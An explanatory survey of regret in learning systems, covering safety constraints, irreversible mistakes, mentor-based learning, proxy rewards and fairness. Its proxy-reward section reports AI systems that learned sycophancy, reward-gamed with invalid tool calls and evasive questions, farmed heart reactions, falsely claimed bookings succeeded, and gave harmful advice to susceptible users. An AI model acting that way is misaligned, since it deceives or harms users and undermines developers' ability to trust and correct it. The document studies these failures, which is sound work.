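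With high probability, no policy the system uses has an expected cost above the limit, and the system's regret is still of order √T. The regret bound is larger than the one for the linear programming methods of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of the number of steps divided by the slack. For a robot with 10 steps per shift and a slack of 1, this factor is 10. If the known safe policy had an expected cost of 0.9, the slack would be 0.1 and the factor would be 100. The guarantee covers only expected costs, so a single fast shift could still have 10 near misses.

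Liu and colleagues also consider a designer who knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. A primal-dual method with a shrinking safety margin then keeps the total violation below a constant that does not depend on T, again with regret of order √T. But this total is a signed sum, and the bound holds because the safety margins, summed over all episodes, offset the summed errors. Zuo and colleagues point out that this argument fails when slack in one episode cannot cancel a violation in another.

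| Method | Prior knowledge of safe policies | Reward regret | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | None, but one must exist | √T | √T, excesses only |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | A strictly safe policy and its slack | √T | √T, excesses only |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | The slack of a strictly safe policy | T^0.93 | T^0.93, excesses only |
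| Zuo and colleagues | The slack of a strictly safe policy | T^(5/6) | Almost constant, excesses only |
| Liu and colleagues, first method | A strictly safe policy and its cost | √T | Zero in every episode |
| Liu and colleagues, second method | The cost of a strictly safe policy | √T | Constant, signed |

The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and all of the bounds hold with high probability.

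### Staying close to a baseline

A business may worry more about losing too much revenue while it experiments than about a separate harm. Wu and colleagues introduced conservative bandits, which have a default arm, such as the message that a shop already uses. At every step, the system's expected total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned by then. With α = 0.1, the shop accepts an expected loss of up to 10 per cent compared with keeping its existing message.

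The system treats any surplus above this minimum as a budget for exploration. Suppose 50 per cent of visitors buy after seeing the default message, so the required minimum is 0.45 sales per visitor. Each showing of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. A new message might produce no sales, which would use up 0.45, so the shop has to show the default nine times before it can safely try the new message once. If later data show that at least 40 per cent of visitors buy after seeing the new message, a trial uses at most 0.05, and showing the default once adds enough to the budget for one trial. A message that leads more than 45 per cent of visitors to buy adds to the budget.

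Wu and colleagues' policy, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that an ordinary optimistic policy would choose. It plays that arm if a pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default. With K alternative arms and a default whose mean reward is μ₀, the constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor. In the shop, that is about 20 lost sales per alternative, ignoring constants. Building the whole budget before exploring would multiply the worst-case regret by about 20. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid an extra term of order K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only to the final total.

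Conservative bandits need little prior knowledge. The designer has to name a default arm, but the system can learn that arm's mean reward with about the same regret as if the mean were known in advance. Efroni and colleagues consider conservative methods too cautious to perform well in practice. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB, but the constraint limited its early exploration.

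A constraint on the running total also lets past gains offset later losses. After 10,000 showings of the default, the shop has a budget of 500 sales. It could then show 1,111 visitors in a row a message that produces no sales and still meet the constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. If the arms had nothing in common, the system could never try an arm that might fall below this minimum. In a linear bandit, however, the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, so the system can learn about the weights from actions close to the baseline. This version assumes the system knows the baseline's reward in each round.

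A budget is less reliable when actions change the state of the world. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that trying a new policy can lead to states from which even the baseline policy has difficulty recovering.

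## What does regret mean when a mistake cannot be undone?

A shop that shows a visitor the wrong message loses at most one sale and can show the next visitor a better message, but other mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They argue that nearly all of learning theory nevertheless assumes that a system can recover from any error.

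A problem called "Heaven or Hell" shows why theorists make this assumption. A system has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a state where the reward is high in every later round, say 1, and the other to a state where it is always low, say 0. The system cannot leave either state.

Suppose the system chooses the first action with probability p, and the first round gives no reward. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) if the first action leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) if the second does. One of these is always at least (T − 1)/2. No system can therefore guarantee sublinear regret, because it finds out which action was right only when it can no longer change its choice.

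A system can make an irreversible mistake even if it only ever repeats its first action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two actions. One keeps the system in its starting state, with a reward of 1 per round, and the other leads to a state with no reward and no exit, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. A system that starts with the same action in both environments and always repeats it will be safe in one and trapped in the other. UCB1 would be trapped within two rounds in both, because it begins by trying every action once.

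### How regret guarantees assume recovery

One way to rule out permanent mistakes is to reset the system. *Where Should Learning Live* (2026) proves a regret bound for a system that works through a series of episodes, each in a fresh sandbox (a sealed test environment) with the same starting state. The harm from a mistake therefore ends with its episode. The loss in each round is at most 1, so a mistake in an episode of 100 rounds adds at most 100 to the total loss. The zero-violation method of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, also relies on restarts.

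Resets are realistic in games and simulations. Elsewhere, they may apply to the system but not to the people it affects. For example, a surgical robot gets a new patient after every operation, even if it permanently harmed the last one.

For systems that run without resets, theorists usually assume that the environment is communicating, meaning the system can get from any state to any other. The diameter, D, is the expected number of rounds the quickest route takes between the worst pair of states. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the best long-run average reward in such an environment does not depend on the starting state. A mistake therefore delays the system but does not lower the average reward it can eventually reach.

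The delay still matters. The paper argues that, when the gaps may be arbitrarily small, the best regret one could expect is of order

√(D × number of states × number of actions × T).

With two states, two actions and a million rounds, this is 20,000 for a diameter of 100, 200,000 for a diameter of 10,000, and two million for a diameter of a million. The last figure is more than the system would lose by earning nothing, and a trap makes the diameter infinite.

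Judging a system only from the state it has reached, as external regret does, also assumes recovery, though less obviously. Every action in Hell earns the same reward, so a system that has chosen Hell has zero regret from the second round onwards and counts as successful by this measure.

Some episodic guarantees have this weakness too. When a system's actions in one episode affect its losses in later ones, the theorem in *Where Should Learning Live* compares the system with alternatives only on the losses that actually arose. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If a system next to a trap has two actions, one of them fatal, and picks between them at random in 5 per cent of rounds, it takes the fatal action with a probability of at least 2.5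 per cent per round. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 200 rounds is therefore at most about 0.6 per cent.

### Why a falling average is not enough

Sublinear regret requires only that the average regret per round tends to zero. Regret of √T over a million rounds allows 1,000 errors that each add 1 to the regret. That is an excellent result for a shop that loses one sale per error, but if the system controls a machine that any error would destroy, the run ends at the first one.

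Small risks accumulate in the same way. A system that survives each round with probability 0.9999 has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. In general, if the risk in each round is q, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − q)^T, or about e^(−qT) when q is small. Survival therefore depends on the total risk, qT. The table shows three ways in which the risk per round might fall as the planned horizon grows:

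| Risk in each round | Total risk | Survival over 100 rounds | Over 10,000 rounds | Over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 0.003% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 1/√T | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The average risk tends to zero in every row, but only a system whose total risk also tends to zero becomes safe.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

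*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds this requirement into its definition of regret. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round, the system observes its situation and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of all rounds' payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

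The benchmark is a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over from an automated one. Regret is the difference between two products:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds) − (system's chance).

If the mentor survives each round with probability 0.99999 and the system with probability 0.9999, their chances of surviving all 10,000 rounds are about 90 and 37 per cent, so the regret is about 0.54. Some earlier work on bandits used the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product over T rounds. By that measure, the regret here is only 0.00009, even though the system will probably not survive.

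The aim is subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, tends to zero as the horizon grows. To achieve this, a system with a longer horizon has to choose more cautious settings from the start. Subconstant regret does not mean that accumulated risk falls during a run.

The system never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who says what they would do in the current situation. The number of questions must grow more slowly than T, so that the system gradually becomes self-sufficient.

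Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization" so that the system can apply the mentor's answers to new situations. If the system is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in another situation, x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

### Why a mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, any system whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

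In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into f equal sections. Within each section, one action is always safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Which action is always safe varies arbitrarily from section to section, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others.

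Suppose L is 1 and a system asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. If there are 100,000 sections, at least 90 per cent of them never get an answer. The system has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0000025, so the total risk is about 1.1 and the chance of survival is about 32 per cent. Now suppose there are 100 million rounds, 100,000 questions and a million sections. Each wrong guess is a tenth as risky, but there are a hundred times as many, so the chance of survival falls to about 0.001 per cent.

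The example requires a mentor whose policy switches back and forth without any pattern. A system can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, a delivery robot might cross a road only if the nearest car is beyond some distance. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1. For any one distance, the robot would cross under some rule and wait under another, but under no rule would it cross when the car is at 30 metres and wait when it is at 60.

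### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues show that subconstant regret is possible for such classes. Their algorithm follows its own judgement in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. In the version that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give, the system keeps a weight for each candidate policy and a record of the mentor's answers. Each round has these steps:

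1. Draw a proposed action, where an action's probability is the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. Find the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than a threshold, ε, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and add the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor even if the situation is familiar, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

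Suppose the robot's threshold is 2 metres, and the mentor has crossed with a car 60 metres away. If the robot proposes to cross with a car 59 metres away, it goes ahead, but with a car 45 metres away it asks first.

The random questions limit how often the system disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much risk each disagreement adds. When the system acts alone, it takes an action that the mentor took in a situation at most ε away, so each disagreement adds a risk of at most Lε. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of disagreements.

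The settings depend on the horizon. If a single number describes each situation and L is 1, the theorem sets ε to 1/√T and has the system ask at random in about T^(3/4) rounds. Ignoring other constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Share of rounds with a random question | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
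| 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The system makes more mistakes over the longer horizon, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls.

### From survival to reward

A system can avoid catastrophe without doing useful work. For example, a robot may stay safe by never crossing a road. The 2024 paper left open whether a system could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, on a single attempt and with few questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that the same algorithm can. To their knowledge, this is the first sublinear regret guarantee for such MDPs with infinitely many states.

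They run the mentor and the system separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the system to Hell, the regret is T − 1. To bound this regret, they split it into two parts:

state-based regret = (mentor's reward along its own path) − (reward for the mentor's actions in the states the system reached)

action-based regret = (reward for the mentor's actions in the states the system reached) − (system's reward).

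In Heaven or Hell, the whole loss of T − 1 is state-based. Judging a system only from the state it has reached leaves out state-based loss.

A learner that leaves the mentor's path can lose up to 1 unit of reward in every remaining round, or about T in all, so its regret on reward is at most about T times the total added risk. In the example with 100 million rounds, a total risk of 0.01 limits regret to at most about a million, or 1 per cent of the highest possible reward. The total risk has to be subconstant, meaning that it tends to zero as T grows, because a risk that only stayed below a constant would give a regret bound linear in T.

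A catastrophe still adds to reward regret only the reward lost before the horizon. If a machine follows the mentor perfectly for 999,000 rounds and then destroys itself, its regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000. A sublinear bound on reward regret alone would allow this in every run. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues is further protected because its subconstant bound holds for every risk that satisfies local generalization, however late the risk arises.

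### What the guarantee assumes

Local generalization can fail if the system describes its situation badly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 millimetre spot and a 3.1 millimetre spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a description based only on size would make two very different cases look alike. They argue that a better description would place the two cases far apart. The system doesn't need the full description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

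Without some assumption of this kind, a single disagreement with the mentor could be fatal, so the system would have to make no mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible in general, even for policy classes with finite VC dimension.

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. A system that copies a mentor with a 37 per cent chance of survival has zero regret and the same 37 per cent chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor must also answer before the system acts. A surgeon supervising an operation may have time to do this, but a driver may have less than a second.

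The designer must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. A finite VC dimension for this class is enough if the situations are not too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. The robot's distance rules do not have a finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm also needs a list of policies that approximates the whole class, and this list can be very long. For a VC dimension of 5 and a million rounds, the general bound on its length is about 10³⁸.

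The guarantee worsens quickly with the number of dimensions, n, that the system needs to describe a situation. Regret and questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this is how long the system has to run before it asks in only 10 per cent of rounds:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 0.875 | 10⁸ |
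| 10 | 0.955 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10²⁰² |

The theorem is therefore of little practical use for a system that describes a camera image by even ten numbers. This is mainly because the system needs examples close to every situation it may meet, and the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. Irreversibility is not the main cause, since Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound for environments in which every error is recoverable has the same exponent. They expect that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

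### Other ways to learn from a mentor

Kosoy's system can do better than its advisor, provided the advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the action that is best in the long run. The system starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor. The system thus learns from the advisor's behaviour which actions are safe, and works out from the rewards and its hypotheses which of them is best.

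Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so the effective horizon H is 1/(1 − γ). Regret against the best possible policy is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). If H is 100 million, regret is about a million and the number of delegations is about 100. However, the bound on regret also grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by at least 1,000, which makes it larger than the highest possible reward. The method therefore best suits a designer who already has a short list of possible environments.

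*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, a 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues, describes a different kind of help. The system specifies a policy and requests a trial run of it, for instance in a simulator. In a large class of MDPs with traps, regret is of order √T, and the system needs to observe only about log T steps of these trial runs. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that both bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and are linear in the worst case. Like Kosoy's, the method also assumes a finite number of states, so a system that runs for long enough could query each one, whereas a robot in a street may never see exactly the same state twice.

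Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make much weaker assumptions about the environment. Their system has a countable, possibly infinite, set of world-models, one of which must be correct. It gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. In each round it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. When the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this worst-case reward, or when that reward is zero, the system has the mentor act instead.

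This pessimism protects against harms that the designers never thought to define. Take an event that has never happened, such as a fire. For a broad class of events, the system's set includes a model that agrees with the correct one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model relative to the correct one until there is a fire. As long as it remains among the models that the system considers, the system will not start a fire itself. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

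(1 − β) / (initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward).

If that initial probability is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 keeps the chance at or below 1 per cent over the system's whole lifetime. The mentor could still cause the event while acting for the system. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so a very pessimistic system will probably not discover Heaven unless the mentor goes there first.

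Cohen and Hutter also prove that the system eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The performance comparison starts from the history the system has already reached, so the result could hold even if the system had fallen into a trap early on. The protection against traps comes from their separate theorem about new events. Cohen and Hutter give no rate of improvement, and state that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. The calculation is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

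In some other designs, a human watches the system and intervenes when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Asking what the mentor would do avoids this problem, because the mentor only has to act safely.

When no mentor is available, a system may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that can either follow a given policy or abstain in each round. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, cautious learning gives sublinear expected regret. If every input is far from anything seen before, the system has no safe way to find out when acting would help, and sublinear regret is impossible. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it is for a trading program that declines a deal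 but not for a car at speed.

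## What if the reward being added up is the wrong one?

Designers calculate a system's regret from the same reward that the system learns to maximise. If that reward is a poor measure of what they want, regret can't reveal the problem, because the benchmark is the action that does best on the same faulty measure.

Suppose a shop wants profit over the next year but rewards its system for clicks, which it can count at once. Message A gets clicks from 10 per cent of visitors and brings in an average of £0.50 per visitor over the year. Message B gets clicks from only 6 per cent but brings in £0.80, perhaps because A promises more than the shop delivers. Each showing of B adds 0.04 clicks to regret, and each showing of A loses £0.30 of profit. With 100,000 visitors, the results are:

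| Visitors who see B | Regret in clicks | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,000 | £0 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | £15,000 |
| 5,000 | 200 | £28,500 |
| 500 | 20 | £29,850 |

The system in the last row learned best but lost the shop the most money. Each click of regret that a better policy avoids costs the shop £7.50. If regret in clicks grows sublinearly, the system shows A to almost everyone in the long run, so the lost profit grows linearly.

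Clicks are a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the designer wants. A proxy does no lasting harm if its best arm is also the best arm for the real aim. If the two can differ, the possible loss depends on how far apart they are. Suppose that, for every arm, the mean of the proxy lies within ε of the mean of the intended outcome. The proxy may underrate the best arm by ε and overrate the chosen arm by ε, so

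regret on the intended outcome ≤ regret on the proxy + 2εT.

With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the second term is 20,000, however well the system learns.

If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the aim, no policy can do well in every case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines regret on the true reward instead of the observed one. It proves that, without any assumption linking the two, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. In the shop, suppose one message earns £0.30 more per visitor, but you can't tell which from the clicks. A policy's loss if A is better and its loss if B is better add up to £0.30 per visitor, so at least one of those losses is £0.15 or more.

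A reward can go wrong when it is a proxy that diverges from the aim. It can also go wrong when the right outcome arrives too late for the system to count it, or when the total doesn't show who bears the losses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

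OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as those to the model's memory of users.

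Before the update's release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The company's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they had the same weakness as the new reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

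OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically instead of adjusting it after each rating, as a bandit algorithm would. The company had released five major updates in about a year, each after new training and tests. It completed the April release on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday. The case is evidence about what user ratings can reward, but not about how a system that learned from them continuously would have behaved.

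### Models that learn from live use

Some developers now retrain their models much more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses programmers' responses to improve two of its models, one of which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

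The other model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases it again. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

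Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It often calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that success on a hard task earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call counts as 0, so the invalid call is the best action and has zero regret. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid calls as failures.

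In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because real users trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for broken code, which a programmer soon notices. The argument is weaker when users like the faulty behaviour, as some did with GPT-4o. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is in doubt.

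Meta found a similar problem when it trained a language model to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis users can attach to its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict the reactions and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, a small weight on the new reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28 per cent.

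Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, although helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight. With too much weight on hearts, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart when a friendly conversation ends, so an affectionate goodbye can earn one without making the conversation better.

Before this training, the reward model had predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of those reactions. But this didn't show that Love reactions measured what users needed. Meta also hadn't trained those ten versions to earn Love reactions, so the test couldn't show how a model would behave once it was trained to earn them.

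### When a few users reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training could go. The researchers used small language models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each cycle, the model replied to simulated users in four settings, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth. They had about 128,000 opening prompts to draw on.

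Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model had to book a flight, hotel or event with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

In the therapy results, the model gave harmful advice even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave harmful answers to them alone. A calculation with invented figures shows why training can favour this. Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10 per cent approve of harmful advice, while 40 per cent of the susceptible users approve of sound advice and 90 per cent approve of harmful advice.

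| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.2% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

If the benchmark is a policy that can give different answers to different types of user, it will target the susceptible ones. A system that gives everyone sound advice then has a regret of 0.01 per conversation, so its cumulative regret grows linearly and reaches 10,000 over a million conversations.

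Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about bookings to another deception, trying to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

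No real people took part, and the researchers built the settings so that harmful answers would sometimes earn good ratings. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real users give them.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

A shop may know which outcome it wants but be unable to use it as a reward because it takes weeks to appear. Suppose message A leads 3 per cent of recipients to buy on the same day and another 1 per cent to buy over the next 30 days. Message B leads 1 per cent to buy on the same day and another 5 per cent over the same 30 days. B sells more in total, but if the later purchases arrive at a steady rate, it takes 15 days to catch up with A. A system that counts sales over a shorter period will learn to send A.

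In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), researchers at the online marketplace Thumbtack, describe what may be a real case of this problem. They studied a system that chose among about five push notifications. Its reward was a same-day signal, but the business's goal was conversions, such as purchases, within 30 days. Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert. But when the researchers compared messages instead of users, the rank correlation between the signal and conversions was about −0.8, so the messages with the best same-day results tended to have the worst conversion rates. Counting the signal over a longer period reversed the relationship.

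Both results can be true at once. Suppose 20 per cent of users tap on message A. Of those who tap, 10 per cent later convert, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. Message B gets taps from 10 per cent of users. Of those who tap, 30 per cent convert, compared with 2 per cent of those who don't. For either message, users who tap are much more likely to convert. Yet A gets twice as many taps as B and converts only 2.8 per cent of its users, against 4.8 per cent for B.

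A correlation of −0.8 across only five messages could easily be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning rather than proof. They therefore simulated the problem with known conversion rates. In one simulation, five messages had rates from 10 to 30 per cent, and the proxy favoured the worst one. The proxy and the outcome still had a correlation of 0.77 across users, but a system that maximised the proxy got half as many conversions as choosing messages at random and a third as many as always sending the best message.

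The team later ran another test with a different reward. Data from randomly chosen messages again suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages whose results after 25 days were middling or poor. The test showed no overall business gain, which the researchers attribute to the messages being too similar. They did not randomly assign users to systems using the old or new reward, so the test does not show how much the better reward helped.

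Waiting for the right outcome also slows learning, because the system must choose without feedback in the meantime. In one simulation, a system whose reward arrived after 14 days had not settled on a good policy by day 60. A fixed horizon also cuts off later outcomes. If a shop stops counting after 60 days, its record of 30-day sales is incomplete for every message it sent after day 30.

### Who bears the regret?

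Suppose 10,000 patients take part in a trial, and the best drug gives each patient an 80 per cent chance of recovery. In each case below, the trial's choices lead to 7,500 expected recoveries instead of 8,000, so cumulative regret is 500.

| Chances of recovery | Cumulative regret | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for everyone | 500 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30% for 1,000 patients, 80% for the rest | 500 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
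| Zero for 625 patients, 80% for the rest | 500 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed Nash regret to distinguish such cases. They treat each round as a different person and replace the ordinary average of their expected rewards with the geometric mean:

Nash regret = μ⋆ − (E[μ of the arm in round 1] × … × E[μ of the arm in round T])^(1/T).

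The geometric mean equals the ordinary average when everyone has the same expected reward and is lower otherwise. Nash regret is therefore never below average regret, and it reaches its maximum, μ⋆, if even one person has an expected reward of zero.

An algorithm with low cumulative regret can have very high Nash regret. Barman and colleagues give an example with one arm that always gives 1 and another that almost never gives anything. A version of UCB tries the second arm at least ln T times, in rounds that can be predicted almost with certainty. The patient in each of those rounds has an expected reward below e^(−T), so the geometric mean of the expected rewards is at most 1/T and Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T. Their own algorithm first picks arms at random, which gives each early patient an equal chance of the best one, and then uses a modified confidence bound. Its Nash regret is of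 order √(K log T / T), close to the best possible rate for average regret.

Part of this improvement comes from uncertainty about who will receive the bad arm. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so the patients' outcomes in that run are what matter. Suppose a coin toss assigns each patient a drug with a mean reward of 0.8 or one with a mean reward of 0.2. Before the toss, every patient's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean is also 0.5. But once half the patients have been assigned to each drug, the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Ghosh takes the geometric mean within each run and proves a bound of nearly the same order. The bound requires every arm's mean to be above some positive minimum, since one trial of a useless drug would otherwise reduce the run's geometric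 mean to zero. Barman and colleagues had considered this measure but preferred to judge each person's prospects before the arm is chosen.

Nash regret also depends on where the reward scale starts, so the scale needs a meaningful zero. If the designer added 10 to every reward, Nash regret in the table's second row would fall from 0.075 to about 0.051, while ordinary regret would not change. The geometric mean is also only one possible compromise. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) treats it as one member of a family of averages that differ in how much weight they give to the people who fare worst.

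A system can achieve low regret by making one group do all the exploring. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example in which two groups share an arm, and each also has a better arm of its own. Suppose the shared arm has a mean of 0.5, and the groups' own arms have known means of 0.6 and 0.7. Over 100,000 rounds, the first group alone would need about 560 trials of the shared arm, for a regret of 56, as in the earlier Lai–Robbins example. By the same formula, the second group alone would need about 130, for a regret of 26.

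If the groups share their data, 560 trials are enough for both. Each trial adds 0.1 to regret in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so total regret is lowest when the first group makes all 560. The first group then gains nothing from sharing, while the second avoids its entire regret of 26. Baek and Farias prove that policies with the lowest total regret have this property under broad conditions.

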